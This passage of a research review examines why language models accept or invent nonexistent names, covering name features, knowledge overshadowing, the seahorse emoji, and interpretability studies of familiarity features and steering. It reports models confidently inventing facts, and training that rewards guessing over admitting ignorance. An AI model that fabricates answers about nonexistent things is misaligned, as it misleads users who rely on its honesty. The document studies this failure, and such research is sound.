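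Search can also mislead a model by returning related pages instead of no results. A search for "Delta Air train crash" is likely to return pages about real Delta accidents and real train crashes, and the model still has to detect that none of them describes the event in the question.

How a model handles a failed search depends partly on its training. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, point out that developers usually train search agents by rewarding correct answers, and don't penalize them for making something up when the search finds nothing useful. A guess therefore scores no worse than admitting ignorance, and occasionally scores better because it is right.

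Zhang and colleagues therefore added a reward for abstaining and adjusted it to how well the model could already answer each question. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose by up to 10.3 percentage points, with only a small drop in the number of questions answered correctly. They measured this on questions that have answers, so the gain for invented names could differ.

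Abstaining is also not always the most helpful response once a model can search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts both a plain refusal and an answer that corrects the premise as proper abstentions on a false-premise question. But only the correction would tell someone who asks about the Delta Air train crash that there was no such crash.

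## What makes one invented name more convincing than another?

A model that answers the same question about a thousand invented names accepts some as real and rejects others. Only the name changes, so the difference must come from the names or from chance.

Jung and Gonen tested whether five features of a name correlate with how often models accept it as real. They asked seven open models four questions about each name and counted how many of the 28 answers were not abstentions. They then calculated the rank correlation between that count and each feature. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, and is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated.

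| Feature of the name | Rank correlation with acceptance | Models showing the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the real name it came from | 0.21 | 7 of 7 |
| Probability that a language model gives the name | 0.19 | 7 of 7 |
| Surprisal at the least expected join between words | −0.20 | 7 of 7 |
| Similarity of the name's words to each other (fastText embeddings) | 0.11 | 6 of 7 |
| Similarity of the name's words to each other (e5 embeddings) | −0.03 | 4 of 7 |

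Models accept invented names more often when the words have low surprisal, meaning that each word is likely given the words before it. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is that probability, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Similarity in meaning between the words matters less, and the measured similarity depends on which embeddings the researcher uses.

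The first four correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but all of them are small. With a rank correlation of 0.2, choosing the higher-scoring of two names would pick the one that models accept more often about 57% of the time. Combining the features might not help much, because the second and third both measure how natural the name sounds. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between kinds of name, such as diseases and elections, rather than between names of the same kind.

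A name's features can matter only if the question leaves the model some choice. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, made up five names for grammatical constructions, including "Pristine Exemplar" and "Reverted Focus". They gave GPT-4 a name, an example sentence and six further sentences, and told it to pick the three that were instances of the construction. GPT-4 replied that nothing matched in only a handful of 2,500 prompts. The name also made no difference to how consistently it sorted the sentences (between 90% and 95% for all five). But the prompt required three choices, and all five names sounded equally scholarly, so GPT-4 might still have rejected a less convincing name.

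### Familiar parts

Invented names differ in how much real vocabulary they contain. Two of PhantomBench's medical collections allow a rough comparison. One consists of disease names that mostly keep at least one real word, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "myelopathy carcinomas". The other includes single made-up words such as "Airsicol" and "Convulorrhea".

All six main models accepted the disease names more often than the names in the other collection. When asked whether the thing existed, they answered yes for 22% of the disease names on average, compared with 10% of the other names. The rate for disease names was also about twice as high for questions about meaning, but only slightly higher for questions about dates (21% versus 18%).

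Real words give a model something to explain. It can describe a "hemophilia lymphoma" by combining what it knows about hemophilia and lymphoma, but it can't get a date from those facts. However, the collections also differ in subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of real words. A better test would blend the words in half the disease names and leave the other half whole.

### Closeness to a real name

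Similarity to the original real name had the largest correlation in Jung and Gonen's analysis. One possible reason is that the model misreads the invented name as the real one, as a person may overlook a spelling mistake, and so answers a question about something that exists.

Jung and Gonen checked how often this happens. They found 3,656 answers that described something real-sounding without repeating the invented name exactly. In half of these, the name in the answer was within a few letters of the name in the question. Only 327 of the altered names occurred in their corpus. Counting all 327 answers as abstentions would lower the overall hallucination rate by 0.45 percentage points.

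Misreading by a few letters therefore explains very little. The check does not cover cases where the model substitutes a real thing with a quite different spelling, because Jung and Gonen could not identify those reliably. A name close to a real one may also be more convincing without any misreading, because it seems more familiar, as global matching models would predict. It is similarly unclear whether misreading or familiarity makes invented software package names convincing when they are close to real ones.

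### Names that come with an answer

Some names suggest an answer even when the model has no facts about the person. For example, a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a birthplace in Russia. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such associations make models answer questions about people who do not exist.

They made up 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes, among them birth city, university and employer. They also linked surnames to particular attribute values. With probability ρ, a person received the value linked to their surname, and otherwise a random one. If there are k possible values, the chance that a person has the linked value is

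ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

With 100 possible cities, guessing the city from the surname alone is right 90.1% of the time when ρ is 0.9 and no better than chance when ρ is zero.

Wang and colleagues then trained small language models on 50 short texts about each of 10,000 of these people, followed by questions and answers about 5,000 of them. The second stage also included questions about people missing from the texts, with "I don't know" as the right answer. Finally, they asked the models about 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones whose names followed the same distribution.

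As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and more often gave the value linked to the surname, so someone who knew the links could better predict what a model would say about a nonexistent person. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

Accuracy on known people fell too, almost entirely because the models said "I don't know" more often. They answered fewer questions about known people and more about unknown ones, so they had become worse at telling the two groups apart (in signal detection terms, d′ fell). A general increase in answering would have affected both groups in the same direction. The models probably got worse at this because a model that can work out most answers from surnames has less need to store facts about each person, and those facts help distinguish known people from unknown ones.

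The experiment shows that predictive names can cause false acceptance, which correlations like those from PhantomBench cannot show. But it compares different models, and within each model all the surnames were equally predictive. To show that a single model accepts some names more readily than others, researchers would have to mix predictive and unpredictive surnames in one training set and compare how often the model refuses each kind.

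A theorem in the same paper suggests how that would turn out. It concerns items labeled +1 or −1. In one region, 99% of items have the same label, like people whose surname gives away their birthplace, and in another the labels are random. The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first region and zero in the second. Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, certain regression methods give new items scores near their region's average, even if the methods fit every training example exactly. A rule that abstains below some threshold score would therefore answer for strangers with informative names and abstain on the rest. The proof covers simplified regression and some idealized neural networks, so for actual language models this is a hypothesis.

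For models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, Wang and colleagues had to use a substitute for ρ. They counted Wikipedia articles that mention the things named in a question (a) and in the model's usual answer (b):

J(a, b) = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either

When J was higher, models rated themselves more confident and repeated the same answer more consistently. The averages appear to include correct answers, so some of that confidence may have been justified.

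One question was which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". J between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times its value for the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the association with the profession overrode the fact about the person. But Adve's name also had a higher J with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the example does not separate the effect of the profession from that of the name. Because J also depends on the model's answer, it can help explain an error but not forecast one.

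### Better-known neighbors

A model can produce a common fact in place of a rare one that resembles it. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that one model answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, and that another named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning. The same group coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), where they found such errors even in models trained only on true statements.

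To measure the effect, they trained models on made-up sequences of tokens. An everyday equivalent would be a text with many sentences in which "Happy New" continues with "Year" and a few in which "Happy Groundhog" continues with "Day". A model that ignores "Groundhog" will write "Happy Groundhog Year". If there are m examples of the common pattern and n of the rare one, the relative popularity is P = m/n. Zhang and colleagues varied P from 2 to 100 and found that the error rate R followed

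R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2 to 20 thus adds as much to the error rate as going from 5 to 50. R is the rate of wrongly giving the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by the rate of correctly giving it to the common prompt.

Errors also increased with model size, and with the length of the wording shared with the common case relative to the wording that distinguishes the rare one. For example, GPT-4o answered 0% when asked in one sentence how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box is to be alive. When a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the usual version of the thought experiment.

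Constants fitted to the made-up sequences predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on other tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%. If the true rate were 50%, that would mean predicting 46% or 54%. The constants forecast the error rate well, but they don't identify which items the model will get wrong.

The formula also breaks down for nonexistent entities because nothing in the training data describes them, so n is zero and P is infinite. The idea behind it may still apply, since a familiar part of an invented name could displace the part that ought to raise doubt. This could explain Mistral 7B's account of the Delta Air train crash, which involved a shuttle train at an airport. Researchers could test this by varying the length and frequency of the familiar part of an invented name while keeping the distinctive part fixed.

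A neighboring name can displace the correct answer even when the model has the relevant fact. In one case in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a model answered "Ian Fleming" with a probability of 0.995 when the right answer was another spy novelist, John le Carré. Le Carré ranked fifth among the model's candidates partway through its processing but 64th by the end.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many of the cases where a model made an error, it answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately.

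Hu and colleagues explain this by how common a cue is and how often it appears with a particular fact. Their example is a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The words "special relativity" appear with Einstein so often that a model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not". On this account, a name's general fame should matter less than how strongly the name is linked to the fact in question.

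One result from medicine also counts against using frequency alone. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching phrases in clinical text to numeric codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts. There was a correlation of only −0.04 between how often a concept occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models made up a code for it, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation. However, hospital notes may be a poor guide to the models' training text, and a numeric code has no familiar parts to make it convincing.

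### Famous fictional things

Some nonexistent entities appear often in training text, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Others, such as the invented city of Norminsk, should not appear at all. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds in 21 open models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*.

Dies and colleagues first confirmed that fictional things were more familiar to models than newly invented ones. On average, models gave higher probabilities to the wording of statements about the fictional things. The researchers then put 100 statements of one kind at the start of a prompt and asked whether an unrelated true statement, such as that Surat is in India, was true, false or neither. They counted how many true statements a model stopped labeling true when the extra text was added.

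| Median share of true statements no longer accepted | After fictional statements | After newly invented statements |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 27% | 51–53% |
| Word definitions | 34% | 49–67% |

The ranges cover two sets of invented statements, one with spelling patterns like those of real names and one with patterns like those of fictional names.

Models therefore respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar things that don't exist. But this experiment measures doubt about true statements, so it does not show which kind models more readily accept as real. Familiarity could make them more or less likely to accept something nonexistent. A model trained on many texts about Bikini Bottom has probably also learned that it is fictional, which would help it reject a question about flights there.

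PhantomBench cannot settle this either, because it discards any name that occurs in its corpus. This is a sensible way to exclude real entities, but it also removes every nonexistent entity that people write about, and some of those may be the most convincing.

### The seahorse emoji

Many people remember a seahorse emoji, but the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard set of emoji, has never added one (Tangermann, *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*). In 2025, many chatbots nevertheless said it existed. When they tried to show it, they often produced a different emoji, corrected themselves, and tried again, sometimes at great length.

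Models make two errors here, asserting that a seahorse emoji exists and printing a different emoji. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, the AI researcher Theia Vogel investigated the second error using a technique called the logit lens.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers, h. After the last layer, the model compares h with a stored list of numbers, u, for every token it can write:

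score of a token = h · u

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The token with the highest score is the most probable. The logit lens applies this last step to the earlier layers as well, which gives the model's provisional output at each stage. The post that introduced the method, *interpreting GPT*, cautions that it shows only some of the information in those layers.

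Vogel found that the model's internal state combined "seahorse" with "emoji". According to an explanation reproduced in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, such a combination for a real emoji closely matches that emoji's stored numbers, so the model prints it. No stored numbers match a seahorse emoji, so the model prints the closest match instead.

Suppose each list had only three numbers, for "emoji", "sea" and "horse", and the model's state was (1, 0.8, 0.6). A fish emoji at (1, 1, 0) would score 1.8, a horse emoji at (1, 0, 1) would score 1.6, and the word "seahorse" at (0, 1, 1) would score 1.4. The model would print the fish emoji. It would then process that emoji as part of the text, and may detect the mismatch and start again.

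This explains why the wrong emoji appears, but not why the model answered yes. Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests two possible reasons. The training text may contain many claims by people who falsely remember a seahorse emoji, or the model may generalize from the many other sea animals that have one.

The timing is some evidence against the first explanation. According to Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*, the online discussion of this false memory and the first reports of chatbots making the error both date to October 2024. Chatbots in use that month had learned mostly from older text, so the discussion can't have caused their error, though earlier, scattered claims could have. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini referred to discussions on TikTok and Reddit, but a later model's knowledge of the discussion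 does not show what misled the earlier ones. More discussion also adds text saying that the emoji does not exist, which could eventually reduce the error.

The explanations are hard to separate because people may have made the same generalization as the model. If they did, their claims and the model's error have a common cause, and both would become more common as the number of sea-animal emoji increased.

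The two explanations predict different answers about other emoji. If generalization is enough, models should also affirm missing emoji for other sea animals, even ones nobody is known to misremember. If human claims are necessary, models should reject those but affirm missing emoji that people do misremember, including ones with few similar real emoji. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a small model, one on text with every mention of a seahorse emoji removed and the other on text with every mention of other sea-animal emoji removed. If the first copy still affirmed a seahorse emoji, human claims would not be necessary.

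### An equivalent of backward associative strength?

Backward associative strength had a correlation of 0.73 with false recall across 55 word lists, while the best feature in PhantomBench had a correlation of 0.21. The gap is partly due to the materials. Without the deliberately weak word lists, the first correlation fell to about 0.38. PhantomBench's names all come from the same few recipes, so they may not differ enough for any feature to predict much. Each name's score is also based on 28 answers, from models that differ greatly in how readily they accept any name.

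Another difference is that backward associative strength adds up the contributions of a whole list, whereas Jung and Gonen measured each invented name's similarity to only the real name it came from. Their measure would miss any familiarity the invented name gains from other names in the category.

In a second test, closer to the psychologists' method, Hu and colleagues used word associations from a large collection of human free-association responses to write 500 everyday questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Four models got between 3.6% and 36.4% of the questions wrong. These overall rates do not show whether stronger associations caused more errors, and the wrong answers were bad choices, not nonexistent things.

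Nobody seems to have built an equivalent measure for nonexistent entities, though the materials exist. For supplied names, researchers could use OLMo 7B, an open model trained on the corpus that Jung and Gonen searched. Before querying the model, they could score each invented name by adding up its similarity to all the real names of its kind, weighted by how often each real name occurs.

For names that models produce themselves, researchers could copy the free-association test. They would show one group of models the real sea-animal emoji one at a time, ask for another emoji of the same kind, and count how often each nonexistent one came up. They could then use these counts to predict which nonexistent emoji a different group of models would affirm. The two groups would have learned from much of the same text, but this is no more of a flaw than people's shared associations are in the original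 test.

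## How does a model register internally that it does not know a name?

A name's plausibility and its closeness to real names only indirectly measure how familiar it is to a model. Several research groups have instead looked inside models for a familiarity signal, meaning activity that differs depending on whether the model has facts about a name.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

The list of numbers that a model revises at each layer has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each one helps to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of simpler parts:

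x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Here x is the model's list, each d is a fixed direction (also a list of 2,304 numbers), each a is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. A typical autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, but training penalizes nonzero strengths, so only a small number are active on any one token. Nobody decides in advance what a feature will represent, so researchers find out by looking at the text that activates it.

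They can also test what a feature does by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's list and letting the model continue:

new x = x + αd

The larger α is, the harder the push.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2 on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, such as who directed a film. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. The entities are all real, so "unknown" means unknown to the model. Some labels are probably wrong, because a model can correctly guess facts about a city it has never encountered.

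For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues then calculated a separation score:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

The researchers scored each feature by taking the share of unknown names on which it was active and subtracting the share of known names. A feature active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. They reversed the subtraction to find features for known names. To find features that work for every kind of entity, they judged each one by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. The best ones were in the middle layers.

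The top feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The top feature for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent basketball player. The researchers found this second feature using real names, but it also responds to at least some invented ones. This fits the PhantomBench finding that models respond to rare real names much as they do to invented ones.

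Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature, scaled to about twice the length of the model's own activation vector, made the model decline almost every question. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to describe. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because the autoencoders came from the version of Gemma without chat training, they suggest that chat training taught the model to use an existing distinction between known and unknown entities to decide when to decline.

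The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. Just before Gemma answers, some of its attention steps draw information from the last token of the name, more strongly when the name is known. Adding the unknown-entity feature weakened this attention even for known names. But when the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favored "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly.

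### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about familiar and unfamiliar names. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

The researchers found a group of features that promote declining to answer and appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. On this account, the model declines unless recognizing the name suppresses these features, so it does not need to establish that Batkin is unknown.

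Steering mostly supported the account. When the researchers strengthened the recognition features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline to answer. The edits also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

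The account explains how a model can make something up about a name it recognizes. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper by other people. Some of the recognition features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline. For a less famous researcher, it declined without steering. Recognizing Karpathy's name seems to have let the model answer even though it lacked the fact it needed.

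An invented name might have the same effect if its parts are familiar enough. "Delta" and "train crash" are both common in training text, and together they could keep the model from declining to answer even though it has no facts about a Delta Air train crash. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model more often accepts PhantomBench names that activate the recognition features more strongly.

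This resembles a failure of source monitoring, but it is probably closer to overclaiming by people who feel knowledgeable. People can sometimes catch a source-monitoring error by checking their memory of the episode. The circuit that Anthropic describes has no comparable step, because when the model recognizes a name, the circuit allows an answer whether or not the model has the fact.

### Models that answer by default

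Not every model declines by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, concludes that Qwen3 1.7B tries to answer unless something, apparently a recent date, leads it to decline. The model declined 147 of 784 factual questions, all about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all the questions about that period mentioned a year. Several features were typical of refusals, but none was typical of wrong answers in general.

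Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it did not answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. These questions were about real facts, but if the same default applies to invented names, Qwen3 1.7B would accept them without having to recognize anything.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models on questions that have no definite answer or lack the information needed to answer them. They compared the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens:

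Δ = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention

A positive Δ means the model leans toward answering, and its sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. The parts of a model that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than the parts that promote abstaining, and the abstaining parts were often too weak to reverse the outcome.

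Strengthening the abstaining parts by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. If abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as a hit and abstaining on an answerable one as a false alarm, d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.1. The edit therefore mostly made the models abstain more often and hardly improved their ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. The models did contain better information, because a small classifier that read these parts separately made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did.

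### Does the model use the features?

Steering shows that a large push along a feature changes the model's answers, but not that the model relies on the feature without steering. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined whether Gemma 2 2B relies on the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in it.

They first confirmed the earlier results. AUROC measures how well a signal separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On 800 entities, AUROC was 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues had reported nearly 100%, but they counted refusals by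 matching set phrases, and by that method the new figure would have been 92%.

Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to chosen values on the last token of the name. In 400 new questions, the feature's unedited value never exceeded 31.7, whereas the published steering pushed it to about 118. When they set it to 15.5, which is high but natural, abstention went from 37.0% to 38.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. At 118, abstention rose to 49.0%.

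They also swapped natural feature values within 148 matched pairs of questions, where one question in each pair was about a known entity and the other about an unknown one. Gemma abstained on 30.4% of the known entities and 58.1% of the unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 points. Copying a feature's value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's question (installation) should raise abstention if the feature is enough to cause it. Copying in the other direction (removal) should lower abstention if the model depends on the feature.

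| | Share of the difference transferred by installation | Share eliminated by removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 12% (−10% to 34%) | 7% (−12% to 29%) |
| Known-entity feature | 5% (−15% to 24%) | 20% (0% to 39%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. They are wide enough that either feature could have a modest effect, but neither seems to account for most of the difference alone.

Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Replacing the model's whole internal state at the rare name with its state at the common name recovered 10.6 of those points. Replacing only the known-entity feature recovered none (−0.2 points). The information that improved accuracy was therefore present at that token, but not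 in that feature alone.

The known-entity feature also separates the two groups better than Gemma's answers do. If the feature's values are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, an AUROC of 0.874 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, while abstention rates of 58.1% and 30.4% correspond to a d′ of about 0.7. The two figures come from different samples of entities, but the gap is large. The feature is therefore probably a better guide than abstention to whether Gemma knows an entity.

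### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

A single feature may be too narrow to capture familiarity, so Che and Li also tested a broader direction, calculated as a model's average internal state for unknown entities minus its average for known ones. They swapped values along this direction in the same way.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on known entities | 30.0% | 30.4% |
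| The same, after installing the unknown entity's value | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Abstention on unknown entities | 74.8% | 58.1% |
| The same, after replacing it with the known entity's value | 71.8% | 41.2% |
| Share of the difference transferred by installation | 89% | 27% |
| Share of the difference eliminated by removal | 7% | 61% |

In Llama, installing the unknown entity's value almost reproduced the normal response to unknown entities, but removing it made little difference. In Gemma, removing the value had a large effect and installing it had a small one.

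Both patterns can arise when a model has more than one signal for declining. Llama's pattern would fit a model in which any one signal is enough, so adding one causes abstention but removing one changes little because the others remain. Gemma's would fit a model that needs several signals together, so removing one prevents abstention but adding one is not enough. Che and Li also suggest that later parts of Llama may compensate for the removal.

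Another test fits this explanation less well. Che and Li edited an earlier layer so that unknown entities looked more like known ones, which reduced abstention, and then restored the direction's original value at the later layer. If that direction were enough to make Llama abstain, restoring it should have brought back most of the lost abstention, but it brought back only 26% in Llama and 9% in Gemma. All these edits affect a single token, so they could miss much of a process that involves several tokens.

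### Detecting an invented name without declining

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier could use the model's internal state to separate the two sets perfectly. The model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

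The invented names were meant to be obvious, so their spelling alone may explain the perfect separation. But activity in one part of the model also separated common real entities from obscure real ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.993), which is harder to explain by spelling.

Galeone and colleagues then tried to use the detection signal to make the model decline to answer. They took the direction from its average internal state for real things to its average for invented ones. This direction separates the two sets perfectly, but adding it while the model answered made the model decline less often. They built another direction from words that open cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately". It also detected invented things, and adding it lowered the share of made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

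Galeone and colleagues also compared the second direction with one built from words that begin refusals, such as "cannot". The cosine similarity was 0.12, which puts the two directions about 83 degrees apart. Even that small similarity may come partly from the word lists used to build the directions, which both include "I" and "The". The angle also doesn't show how a model will behave, since it was similar in Llama 3.2 1B, which declined every question about an invented thing. They conclude that the angle cannot predict how easily a behavior can be steered.

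With the detection direction turned 15 degrees towards refusal, refusals rose from 13% to 60% on 30 questions with plausible invented details, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. It is unclear whether the turn was necessary, because the larger test did not include the original direction. In a preliminary trial with 20 invented things, the original direction produced 85% refusals and the turned one 90%.

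### Familiarity as a matter of degree

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether the internal signal varies with how familiar a name is. The test used the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, sorted into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. A classifier read each model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. In the largest model from each of four families, the classifier separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that used only the spelling reached 0.79, so spelling explains some of the separation but not all of it.

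In models with extra training on Polish text, the familiarity score also rose with popularity, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11. Polish training seems to be the cause, because in the two models Brzezinka measured before and after it, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a name's familiarity score in one model will hold for another.

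Brzezinka then steered Gemma 4 12B along the difference between its average states for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing the model's state towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random pushes of the same size never led to a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

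But a familiarity signal does not make a model decline to answer unless training has connected the signal to declining. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models all carried the signal, yet none declined once in 1,600 answers. Gemma 4 12B declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this difference as a general caution about biographies in addition to the familiarity signal.

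### Why steering worked in one study and swaps did little in another

The experiments used different models and edited different tokens by different amounts. The table gives the size of each edit relative to the length of the model's internal state. Some of these relative sizes were calculated from the published settings.

| | Model | Tokens edited | Relative size | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
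| Che and Li, published steering | Gemma 2 2B | end of the name to end of the prompt | about 2 | 33% → 79% |
| Che and Li, high value | Gemma 2 2B | end of the name | about 2 | 37% → 49% |
| Che and Li, natural value | Gemma 2 2B | end of the name | about 0.2 | 37% → 38.5% |
| Kazei | Qwen3 1.7B | end of the prompt | 0.9 | 0% → 30% |
| Brzezinka, well-known athletes | Gemma 4 12B | every token, including the answer | about 0.4 | 24% → 100% |

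The size of an edit clearly matters, since only the larger of Che and Li's two edits at the end of the name had a clear effect. Position matters too. The edits in the first two rows push the same feature about equally hard, but the effect was almost four times as large when the push continued to the end of the prompt.

Brzezinka's push was relatively small but acted on every token, so it kept influencing the model throughout the reply. Kazei's acted once, just before the first word. It made 97% of the replies open with typical refusal wording, such as "As of", but only 30% went on to decline and the rest answered. Forcing the model to begin with those words produced refusals about as often. A single push can apparently change how a reply starts without changing what follows.

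The choice of direction and model may also matter. A difference between averages can mix familiarity with popularity, spelling and anything else that distinguishes the two groups, whereas Che and Li's main tests changed a single feature. Gemma 4 also declined most questions about unfamiliar athletes before any steering, so it already had a tendency that steering could strengthen or suppress. It is not known whether steering could make the models that never decline start declining.

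Brzezinka's result therefore does not contradict Che and Li's. It shows that a sustained push along this direction can control refusals in one model. As Brzezinka acknowledges, it does not show that the model's normal refusals depend on the direction. The experiment also used only 42 athletes per group, and it used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it. A fairer comparison would swap natural values between matched questions in Gemma 4, with athletes who were not used to find the direction.

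### A signal can forecast an error without causing it

A signal can help predict a model's errors without causing them, as long as it varies with the errors and can be measured before the model answers. For example, one group's free-association answers help predict another group's false recalls. Likewise, the known-entity feature can help predict how Gemma will respond even if changing that feature alone has little effect.

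Knowing the cause would still help forecasters judge when a forecast is likely to stop working. A signal that merely accompanies the error may stop predicting it when developers retrain the model or users ask another kind of question. Qwen3 14B never declined in Brzezinka's test, so a forecast that unfamiliar names lead to refusals would have been wrong every time. For Gemma 4, the same forecast would be right much more often about athletes than about cities. Forecasters therefore have to combine a familiarity score with evidence of how readily the particular model declines that kind of question.

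Predicting which invented names a model will accept is harder still, because a signal that separates real names from invented ones may not separate the invented names it accepts from those it rejects. When Brzezinka looked only at obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity signal in Gemma 4's middle layers barely distinguished the athletes the model described from those it declined to describe (AUROC about 0.6). Activity in later layers distinguished them almost perfectly (0.96 to 0.98).

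## Do models invent the same names repeatedly?

Researchers made up the athletes and treaties in the last section, so they had a list of names to score before the model saw them. A forecaster has no such list when the model produces the names itself. But if a model keeps producing the same names, or different models produce the same ones, the forecaster can use names from earlier outputs as the list.

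### Why software packages suit the question

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries. The main ones are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Each name in a registry belongs to one package, so a lookup shows whether a package of that name exists. This is much clearer than searching the web to find out whether a train crash happened. Models also name packages whenever they write code, so researchers can collect thousands of invented names without asking for them.

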